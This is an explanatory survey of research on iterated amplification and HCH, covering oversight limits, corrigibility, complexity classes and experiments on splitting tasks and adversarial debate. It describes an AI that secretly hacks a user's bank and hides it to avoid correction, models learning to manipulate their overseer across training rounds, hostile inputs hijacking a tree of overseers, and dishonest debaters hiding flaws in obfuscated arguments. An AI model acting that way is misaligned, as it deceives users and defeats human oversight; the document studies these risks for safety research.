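With logarithms to base 2, a question that is half as likely is one bit more complex. Now take the subquestion "When did this event happen?" It could come up when someone asks whether the event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose 64 equally likely questions lead to it, and each has 16 subquestions. The chance of picking the subquestion is then at least

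64 × μ(Q) × ½ × 1/16 = 2μ(Q)

so it is at least one bit simpler than the questions it came from. If only 32 questions led to it, this argument wouldn't guarantee any reduction. A subquestion has to lose more than five bits of information about where it came from.

Christiano hoped that repeatedly splitting questions would end in ones simpler than the simplest attack. He was sure his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, but expected someone to find a better definition. The argument also needs the simplest questions to be safe, which he thought people could test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He thought that people looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing questions at random, which would make it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million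 (10⁸) random questions. In *Universality and security amplification*, he felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between the first attacks would appear.

Saunders called a person who works under this kind of restriction a low-bandwidth overseer. Every message they read, including the replies to their own subquestions, must come from a limited set. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much as the time allows. Saunders calculated that 10⁸ to 10³⁰ messages is roughly the number of possible phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Because the set is limited, developers could in principle write down a person's reply to each message and replace the person with the list. Anyone who thinks a tree of such lists couldn't do a task should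 also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

### What gets lost in small pieces

Limiting people to small messages also withholds information they need. If nobody is allowed to read a whole French sentence, the translation will get worse, because a translator's skill depends partly on seeing how the words fit together. Christiano accepted this loss. He expected that, after enough splitting, the system might not know any French and could only suggest using a dictionary. It would have to recover the skill by consulting outside sources, including human translators.

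Moral judgement depends on context too. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered an assistant who has to drive someone to an important meeting and might run over a pigeon on the way. It matters whether the pigeon is a common one in an overcrowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. The person who assigned the drive would have to pass on the full context or list every trade-off in advance. Armstrong thought that passing on the context would defeat the purpose of delegating, and that for anything complicated, listing every trade-off would be as hard as specifying a friendly AI.

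Wei Dai applied the translation example to corrigibility. Helping someone without taking control away from them requires understanding what they mean, guessing what they would object to, and balancing the request against their other interests. Much of this knowledge may be like a translator's, which people can use when they see the whole situation but can't write down as rules. If so, an overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a sentence was ambiguous. The system could try to learn corrigibility from people outside the tree, but large pieces of a problem could again corrupt them, and small pieces would again leave some of their knowledge unused. Wei Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

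Christiano gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals. He considered this a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought developers had a better chance of preventing that, because the AI would have to actively work against correction. He also expected a competent AI to avoid the original mistake.

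This distinction answers part of Wei Dai's objection, because an overseer with little context may still be able to avoid deliberately deceiving people. But Christiano also needed the system to be competent enough for later corrections to improve it, and he agreed that the objection mattered most here. If the AI doesn't recognise that the user would object, it has no reason to ask, and the user may never learn that something needed correcting.

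### What the prize rewarded

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed several problems he thought might be fatal. The first was that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human and impossible to split up safely. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for the argument about learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, and Saunders $2,000 for explaining the low-bandwidth restriction, which Christiano said would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

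Langlois argued that splitting up messages protects the people but not the system they form. Meta-execution can carry out any computation. For example, one reference could stand for a Turing machine's tape and another for the position on it. A particular tree might not behave this way, but computer systems often turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs even though nobody designed them to. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a computer strings together pieces of the code already there to make it do something new. Similarly, an attacker might send the tree an input that makes its members carry out a harmful program, even though each handles only a harmless fragment.

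Small messages were supposed to protect well-meaning people from corruption, but they bring back Yudkowsky's objection by making those people more like the operators of a Turing machine, who can't see what they are helping to do. Saunders added that if the designers accept this risk and hope that harmful inputs are rare, small messages may make such inputs harder to detect. In a note on an earlier proposal, Christiano wrote that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible.

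### Drift from round to round

Armstrong doubted that "preserving alignment" was a meaningful goal. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. With that power, the same filter might do harm. Each round of amplification produces a model that has more options and that people use for more important tasks. Showing that A[n+1] is safe on A[n]'s tasks therefore reveals little about whether it is safe on the new ones. Armstrong described the process as a random walk through the space of possible minds, with imperfect checks at each step and no reason to expect a good result.

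He also described ways the drift could acquire a direction. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The next model learns to produce plans that win H's approval quickly, and after a few more rounds the models may be extremely good at manipulating H. By then H also depends on them to summarise information and predict what each plan would do. If the models shared a bias, they could control H's decisions using only true statements and without conspiring.

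Under perfect imitation, a round only adds another level to the tree, and the new model copies whatever H chose. But if people at every level pick their favorite of four different plans, a plan that comes out of ten levels has been selected from about a million. The tree as a whole has done a large search for persuasive plans, even though each person compared only four.

Armstrong worried about the humans as well. He could imagine overseeing one round, satisfied with his own judgement but distrustful of whoever would oversee a more powerful model later. He might then, perhaps for moral reasons, train his assistants to manipulate that person in what he considered the right direction.

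Wei Dai replied that the guest post Armstrong mainly relied on had left out corrigibility, which was central to how Christiano expected the scheme to stay aligned. The models were supposed to keep trying to help the user and leave the user in control, so that later rounds could correct earlier mistakes, rather than carry a fixed set of values from round to round. How much error builds up depends heavily on how strong this correction is. If every round adds an error of one unit in a random direction, the typical total after 100 rounds is 10 units. If selection pushes every error in the same direction, the total is 100. But if each round also removes half of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds two. Wei Dai warned that corrigibility might only look easier to learn than values because people hadn't examined it as closely. Armstrong had repeatedly tried to make a strong form of corrigibility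 work and failed, for reasons that seemed fundamental to him.

He was more hopeful about stopping early. A person working with A[10] might be better than any unaided human at figuring out what people value, and could use the answer to design a safe AI by other means. Alignment then wouldn't have to last through an unlimited number of rounds, but he didn't think people usually presented the scheme this way.

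### Forbidding the dangerous moves

Hubinger would deal with such dangers by adding prohibitions to the instructions people receive. This makes the tree somewhat less capable, and with enough rules it would be safe only because it could do almost nothing. He also thought HCH needed high-bandwidth oversight and doubted that low-bandwidth oversight could do very much. The people in his version would therefore have the context they need to judge a request, but they could also read a whole attack.

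Instructions help more with some of these dangers than with others. A rule against running programs that nobody understands deals with both the Turing machine and the weather forecaster, although the tree loses the forecasts. Limiting how many candidates people may compare makes search safer, but they will miss some good ideas. It is hard to write a rule against bad arguments that seem convincing, because anyone who has fallen for one thinks it is good.

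The people could refuse whole subjects instead. Under one proposal, they would reply that they couldn't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose. Wei Dai objected that HCH would then be unable to help with moral and social progress, and added that rivals might force problems in decision theory on its users. The proposer accepted the loss on political questions, hoping that a later and better-designed AI could deal with them, but was more worried about decision theory because people might need it to finish solving alignment.

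People may also break their instructions for good reasons. Another commenter noted that someone in the tree could face a stronger reason to ignore the rulebook than any that came up in training, and that a good person should sometimes ignore it. A perfect imitation of that person would ignore it too.

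## Whether hard problems can be split into small questions

A tree of honest, careful people is only worth building if it can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. It can add up a long list because the list can be split into two shorter ones and their sums added together. It is much less clear that scientific research can be split this way. When Christiano introduced capability amplification in 2016, he also proposed a way to describe where it would stop working.

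### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano started with a class of policies, 𝒜, that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. He wrote A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is reachable from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C, or some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

In other words, a chain of policies leads from A to C, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. The chain has to stay inside 𝒜 because developers must be able to run every policy in it. Ideally, they could reach every policy in 𝒜 from the trivial policy, which never answers anything.

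An obstruction divides the set of policies 𝒜 into a lower part and a higher part, such that amplifying a lower policy never gives anything as good as a higher one. If some policies are unreachable from the trivial policy, an obstruction exists. Its lower part contains the trivial policy and everything reachable from it, and its higher part contains the rest. If amplifying a lower policy gave something as good as a higher one, the higher one would also be reachable, so it would belong in the lower part. Christiano wanted researchers to look both for methods that reach more policies and for obstructions proving that nothing more is reachable.

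His own example of an obstruction is a function f stored in his head. It takes a string of zeros and ones of any length and returns a zero or a one, chosen at random for each string. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to read him the string, one digit per second, and hear his reply.

If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, Christiano can hear at most N digits, so his contribution depends only on f's values for strings of up to N digits. The lower part of the obstruction contains every policy that needs only those values. Amplifying such a policy gives another of the same kind, which can't evaluate f on any string of N + 1 digits.

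If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400. Two copies of Christiano could each listen to half of a string of 86,401 digits, but their answers would be two unrelated coin flips. Even a million copies, each hearing part of the string, would give no information about the value for the whole string.

Whether this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, any other noise would do as well. Christiano thought that if f holds details of his values, an AI could manage for a while with some basic facts, such as that people don't want anything terrible to happen and want to stay in control. It could learn the rest from them later. The worst case is that f holds knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI without that knowledge might lose out to one that has it.

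Human skills can closely resemble f. In the discussion under MIRI's text, Christiano credited Wei Dai with pointing out that a skill like the translator's may be unavailable to people who see only fragments. Unlike f, such a skill has sources outside one person's head, so the tree could relearn it. It is still unclear whether people who never had the skill could work out together how to acquire it.

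### Theories that take more than a day to learn

Christiano also imagined people who each live for one day, have never encountered calculus, and must write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in a day, whatever they read. Leaving notes for a successor doesn't solve this, because the successor also starts without calculus and has only a day. The group as a whole would have to understand relativity even though no member did, and individual members would still have to write sentences that explained it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

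Yudkowsky similarly imagined people who each have only one day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation without simply operating a machine that runs an AI they don't understand.

To lower a neural network's loss, it helps to know how the slope of the loss will change as the parameters change. The Hessian is a table of these rates of change. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, which is far too many to write out. Hessian-free methods only need the effect of the table in one direction, v, at a time, and can estimate it from two slopes:

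Hessian × v ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)) / ε

Here θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and ε is a small number.

Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday counterpart. People can understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Even if such a metaphor exists, people who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

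Once somebody has written down the formula and supplied the two slopes, however, a person who knows only arithmetic can carry it out. Christiano argued that any knowledge people can formalise can also be divided among many people who each work only briefly. Intuition helps someone reach conclusions that would take a long time with the formal rules, but a large tree can do that longer work. This argument works well for using calculus but is less convincing for inventing it, because the inventors need some idea of which rules are worth writing down.

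In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's without acting as "human transistors" who blindly carry out steps. He was optimistic about getting good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether any had appeared, and thought none had. Christiano replied that work on some physics problems, which he considered easier than Yudkowsky's, was progressing reasonably but much more slowly than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

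Some people reach results by a route that they can't explain at all. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden insights. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, x, have the same sum as the numbers to its right. This means that

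x² = n(n + 1)/2

A tree could have a different person check each possible n. The person with 288 would find that 288 × 289 / 2 = 41,616, which is 204², so the house is number 204. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested series of divisions, that solved all such problems. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to his mind. The people in the tree would find the house but not the general solution, unless one of them thought to look for it.

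Explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's work, since later mathematicians confirmed nearly all of it. But according to the post, such steps probably could not reproduce the intuitions that led him to it. This is a problem for oversight as well as capability, because the overseer is supposed to know everything the model knows. If an AI found theorems as Ramanujan did, HCH might be able to check its proofs without knowing how it chose what to prove.

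One reply was that HCH could analyze the AI's reasoning, learn why it works, and then reason the same way. But the commenter warned that the work this takes might grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the AI's computation. For example, if each extra step in the AI's reasoning doubled the work of understanding it, 100 extra steps would multiply the work by about 10³⁰.

### A week or ten minutes

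Each person in these examples has little time, which may matter more than the number of people. A commenter on the critique thought that uploading a human mind to a computer and running it 10,000 times faster would take at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning. The commenter didn't see how HCH could do that without its members becoming human transistors.

Christiano asked whether the commenter really believed that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He could imagine them falling short on problems that need unusual creativity or complex ideas that someone has to handle intuitively. But he didn't understand how they would fall short on brain uploading, where different people could pursue different approaches, check each approach against different constraints, and compare several hypotheses with many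 separate observations.

The commenter agreed, and thought that large teams working for a week each could plausibly reproduce any intellectual progress humans can make. But they were more sceptical about replacing the 100,000 scientists with a trillion who had ten minutes each. If a working week is 40 hours, the trillion would work about 40,000 times as many hours in total. The commenter still doubted that ten million of them could do what one scientist does in a week.

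The commenter argued that scientists with too little time can't do new work, because each starts with the same knowledge and must first learn what the others have found. If this takes two days of a five-day week, three days are left for new work, so 100,000 scientists have 300,000 useful days a week. Scientists with only ten minutes each would spend all of it catching up, so even a trillion of them would have no useful time. The commenter guessed that a week was long enough and half an hour wasn't.

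Catching up may also take longer as the project goes on. Another commenter could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week absorbing earlier work, then vanishing and leaving the next scientist to do the same. Whether a week is enough therefore depends on how well the scientists can summarise what they know.

Christiano thought no one person would need to absorb a whole theory. One person could be responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B, while a third worked with "the theory that satisfies both A and B" and asked the other two for details. He wanted to know what a person with the whole theory in their head can do that a group can't do when each member holds only part of it.

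One objection was that good searches often learn as they go. A chess player who discovers a weakness in one line of play will look for it in others. If separate people explore the separate lines, the discovery has to pass from one branch of the tree of questions to another. Christiano replied that anyone who needed the discovery could ask for the other branch's work to be repeated. This would be very wasteful with real people, but the tree only defines the right answer, and a trained model would supply most of the replies in one step. His reply addresses only discoveries that someone knows to ask about, and a chess player often notices a useful similarity without looking for it.

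Giving everyone a week would avoid many of these difficulties, but training needs examples of people at work. A thousand examples take about a month of someone's working time at ten minutes each, and about 20 years at a week each.

### HCH as a model of computation

The scientists in Christiano's example work one after another, which Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls iteration. For a problem x and three people, it is

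f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The first person starts from scratch. Each person passes notes with a partial answer to the next, who also learns how many people are still to come. The notes must be short enough to write and read in the time available. In recursion, people can instead ask other people questions, and those people can do the same, up to a limit on the total number of people. HCH is recursion without that limit.

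Researchers work out what such a tree could compute by modeling each person as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve is called P. A tree of these algorithms can solve problems that seem far outside P.

One example is the statement "For every x there is a y such that x ≠ y", where x and y can each be 0 or 1.

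1. The person at the top asks two people whether the rest is true, one for x = 0 and the other for x = 1. Because the statement says "for every x", the person answers yes only if both of them say yes.
2. Each of those two asks two more people, one for y = 0 and the other for y = 1. Because the statement says "there is a y", one yes is enough.
3. The four people at the bottom have a value for both variables and only check whether the values differ. Two of them say yes, one on each side, so the answer at the top is yes.

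If the statement were "There is a y such that, for every x, x ≠ y", the four people would give the same replies, but the answer to the top-level question would be no.

Deciding whether a formula is true when its n variables alternate between "for every" and "there is" takes a tree of depth n with 2ⁿ people at the bottom. Each person either fills in a variable or checks a formula in which every value is known. With 100 variables, the bottom level has about 10³⁰ people. Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory translates into a formula like this. These problems make up the class PSPACE, which computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, is larger than P.

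Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced this way of measuring alignment proposals in their paper on debate, and Hubinger applied it to several others in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that a polynomial-time human can consult an optimal model, which can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly.

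His original proof used a chain of people. Each person receives a full description of a Turing machine, including the contents of its tape, then performs one step and passes on the new description. The tape's contents have to fit in a message that a polynomial-time person can read, so the proof only covered problems in PSPACE.

His *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (July 2020) describes a way around this in which nobody receives the whole tape. One person might be asked what state the machine is in at step i, and another what symbol is at a particular position on the tape at that step. Each can answer by asking a few similar questions about step i − 1, and so on back to the start. Even a very large step number fits in a short message, since 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write. This lets weak HCH solve problems in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

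| Proposal | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unaided human | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Imitative amplification, ordinary HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | Solvable by a program that always finishes |

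Strong HCH can solve harder problems because people can pass on references to texts too long for anyone to read. All these results are lower bounds, so a proposal might solve harder problems than the table shows. The table doesn't help us choose between imitation and approval. In Hubinger's proof for approval, the human rates answers by how close they are to the human's own, so HCH is again the optimum.

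The proofs show that a tree can do an enormous computation even with small messages and short lives, but someone has to supply the program. The people in Hubinger's proof follow a Turing machine that already solves the problem, whereas Yudkowsky asked how people would invent a method that nobody had given them. The people in the proof also work exactly as he feared, carrying out steps without knowing what the program is for. None of these results covers the random function, because no program computes it.

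Polynomial time is also a poor description of what a person can compute. One commenter said they could solve small instances of problems thought to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows as problems get larger, while people have a fixed amount of time and attention. People also make mistakes, and even a few can ruin a computation that long.

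Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and an optimal model would solve some, then nobody can build the optimal model. Safety arguments about it therefore don't establish that a real model is safe. The commenter noted that this assumed P is smaller than PSPACE. Since Hubinger's correction, the argument no longer needs that assumption, because mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimal model don't necessarily apply to real models, and said developers would need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal. He described his proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory.

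### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with experience at technology startups, thought ordinary offices provided better evidence. In 2022, he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that it would fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. He presented this as an uncharitable rant about his intuitions, not his considered opinion, but defended much of it in the comments.

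Wentworth's main argument was that finding a good way to split a problem is the hard part. Production lines and competitive markets are examples of good splits. Companies could make a lot of money by reliably finding new ones, but they still struggle to do so. Wentworth argued that a business owner who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows how to write contracts will usually produce a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. He had seen the same thing happen with product designers and programmers. He also thought Ought's early experiments, in which people worked on a problem in short shifts, seemed to confirm this.

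An engineer who agreed with him had worked on many teams of about ten people. Such a team could design a better and more complex device than any member could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with heavily overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't have suggested. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if it were given instead to 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

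Wentworth believed that a single subproblem people can't split could ruin the whole scheme. As stated, this is too strong, because a problem that one person can finish in the time allowed doesn't need splitting. The engineer's example again suggests that how much time each person gets matters a great deal.

Several people replied that HCH lacks some of the main causes of trouble in real organisations. Wei Dai pointed out that employees have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. Economists attribute much of the waste in firms and markets to these differences. Copies of one person would largely share the same aims, which should remove most office politics, such as taking credit for other people's work or hiding information to protect a budget. Some may remain, since Wentworth expected people to keep reflexively playing down evidence against their own answers.

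He also thought shared aims weren't enough, because the startups he had worked at, with about 20 people each, mostly had them and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which greatly reduced the negotiating. Before that, even though no one was trying to cheat, it had been hard to know how much each activity mattered to one person and burdened the others.

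Wei Dai answered that HCH has, in theory, unlimited free labour to find such things out. A company has to economise on managers and meetings, whereas the tree could assign a thousand people to check whether two others had understood each other. Shah added that designers could prepare elaborate working methods once and use them everywhere, because every part of the tree is the same model, while a human organisation has to teach its methods to each new employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if the scheme depends on this, proposals should make it more central and researchers should be testing it on people now.

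Free labour removes failures that come from saving money on staff, such as unchecked work and overloaded managers. It doesn't give any one person more time, so it can't help when the solution requires someone to understand the laser and the algorithm together. Shah noted that a hundred rounds of training with two subquestions per person would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. His evidence comes from organisations vastly smaller than Shah's tree, but Shah made his point without identifying the strategies.

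Another reader thought bureaucracies fail because subordinates have to do what they're told, whereas in HCH the person who asked the question can compare several reports and reject any of them. Wentworth answered that people in real organisations can do this too. Government intelligence agencies, for example, exist to inform the decisions of the person at the top, and he thought they worked no better than other organisations. Being able to reject reports only removes errors that the person at the top can recognise. If that person can't tell real expertise from a prestigious imitation, they probably can't tell who else could judge it either.

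Wentworth thought a misunderstanding at the top was just as hard to fix by delegating. Programmers often build the wrong thing even after a manager has explained the whole problem, because a question in words only approximates what the person wants. A critic suggested passing the original question to many independent teams, which would try different approaches, criticise each other's work and ask about anything ambiguous. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort this way. If a cautious group failed, the critic expected it to admit that it couldn't answer rather than give a confident wrong answer.

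This would catch mistakes that at least one team noticed. Wentworth worried about questions that no team thought to ask, because watching the tree work doesn't reveal what it has missed unless the observer already knows. Before anyone relied on HCH, he wanted a full list of what the people in it would have to do for it to work. The critic replied that if developers could write such a list, they probably wouldn't need the people.

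## Experiments on splitting and recombining work

Since 2018, researchers have tested parts of amplification on puzzles, novels, film reviews and medical papers. Wentworth thought the hard part was finding a good way to split a task, but in several of these experiments a programmer chose the split in advance. Those results are better evidence about whether a system can use a split than about whether people or models can find one. Most of the experiments tested ability but not alignment, because few included anyone trying to mislead the others.

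### Splits written by a programmer

Christiano and colleagues ran the whole training loop in 2018, but with a short program in place of the human H. They chose five puzzles for which they could write down a correct way to split any question. In one, a table shows where each of 64 items moves in a single shuffle, and the question is where an item ends up after many shuffles. For 37 shuffles, the split is:

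1. H asks the model X where the item is after 18 shuffles.
2. H asks X where an item starting from that position is after another 18.
3. H looks up one more shuffle in the table and gives the result.

X learns to answer questions about 18 shuffles in the same way, from the answers to two questions about nine. The table lookups are always correct, so the system has reliable facts to build on, but nobody tells X the right answer to any larger question.

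Christiano and colleagues also trained a model directly on the right answers. X learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as this model, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of right answers, while the amplified version consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because the imitator H′ could learn the simple splitting rules from that many examples and then take over from H. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and it lagged slightly on questions that needed more levels of splitting. The errors stayed manageable, partly because the puzzles only became harder once X could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

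The loop can therefore be stable without any outside check on the final answers, which wasn't obvious because the model starts by answering at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this result doesn't show whether people can split interesting real problems. The result is also almost no evidence about alignment, since H was a program that halved numbers and had no good intentions for X to preserve.

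Three years later, a group at OpenAI that included Christiano tried something similar with people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, although the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries for every level without reading the book. At the higher levels, they worked from summaries that an earlier model had written, which makes this the closest of these experiments to imitative amplification.

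Wu and colleagues also trained versions by reinforcement learning on people's choices between two summaries, so their results bear on the dispute between imitation and approval. They tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which none of the models had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but its average rating was well below that of the human summaries. At the largest model size, reinforcement learning did significantly better than imitation. The imitation-trained model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir moves from the brutality of politics to a woman named Laura with breast cancer to American policy in the Middle East.

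The models trained by reinforcement learning had also received much more data. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with a smaller model on short passages:

| Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 choices | About equal |
| 20,000 written summaries | 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices | Reinforcement learning clearly better |

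Choosing a summary also took a person only a third as long as writing one. This supports Christiano's preference for ratings, at least for a model that can't yet write as well as the people it copies.

Splitting the work made the summaries somewhat worse. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. People judged each summary only against the text the model was given, so they couldn't notice mistakes made at lower levels. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also described a problem that dividing the book better might not solve. A novel may build up love or resentment through many small details, each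 too minor for a chapter summary. The top-level summary then leaves out a main theme, even though no step contains an obvious mistake.

The tree helped with oversight in one way, since a reader who doubted a statement could trace it back to a passage in the book. But nobody tested whether a model would use the tree to mislead a reader, and the people who wrote the training data had no influence over how the program split the work.

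### People working in short shifts

In the relay experiments that Ought (2018) described, participants had to work out how to split the problem themselves. Each person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Ninety-eight people signed up, and in 281 attempts at 40 puzzles they solved four.

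The attempts add up to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per puzzle. One participant later described opening a ten-page document about everything that others had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading such a document took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when others had left a specific request in the notes, such as a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Christiano's critics had predicted that people would struggle to catch up in very short shifts, and specific requests partly solved this problem.

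But four out of 40 is weak evidence against decomposition. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone however long they had, and strangers sometimes left bugs in the code for others to find. To know how much the short shifts hurt performance, Ought would have needed a comparison group whose members each worked for 70 minutes without a break.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people, many of them from AI research organisations, split up questions recursively. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. The group needed at least one to two hours for a question that one person can answer in five to ten minutes, so it finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve these questions reliably with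 more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It suspected that the experiments hadn't yet reached the most difficult part.

Distillation is supposed to spare the finished model this extra work, but people would still have to do it to produce training examples. Ought concluded that the time limit made the pace frantic and the task harder than necessary, and it became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write. The participants were all people who wanted the group to succeed, so the sessions tested ability, but not how a group would cope with a member who didn't want that.

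### Judging an argument without seeing all of it

In 2019, Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers and added an adversary. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so could never read the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to fool the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between two expert answers. Neither expert could lie about quotations from the review.

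Ought couldn't show that the honest expert won reliably. It had hoped participants would discover good strategies by playing, but most of their ideas only suited this game. The games also grew very large. The one that ran for more than two months without an answer had 22 participants, who worked on 42 subquestions in 195 assignments. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

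Ought (2020) simplified the task further. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a short argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of an argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the evidence. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 of these estimates.

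| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges accepted only one false claim in the bottom row, which looks promising, but Ought chose the pass mark and the method of combining judges' estimates separately for each row after seeing the results. With three other settings, accuracy on the same arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for answering "false" every time.

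Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for a long argument to succeed. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 15% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Lowering the pass mark lets more true claims through, but also more false ones.

Ought examined the false claims that passed under one setting. One was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would realise they were immature adults, since one had already graduated from college, but no short quotation made this clear. In most of these cases, the judges also failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't point this out, because experts could only reply with quotations and missing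 evidence can't be quoted. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that show a film is good without writing a sentence that praises it.

About half of the arguments defended false claims, so this experiment is relevant to deception. But the adversary was a person with a one-page review and some carefully chosen quotations. That is a mild test for a method that has to withstand models more capable than their judges.

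### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debates between people exposed a more general difficulty, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so long and complex that the honest debater couldn't find the fatal error in it. *Debate update* (2020) reports that Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules to stop several other dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it had meant, but none of the changes stopped this one.

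Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The judge doesn't understand the quick test. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that there is no factor in the first, none in the second, and so on.

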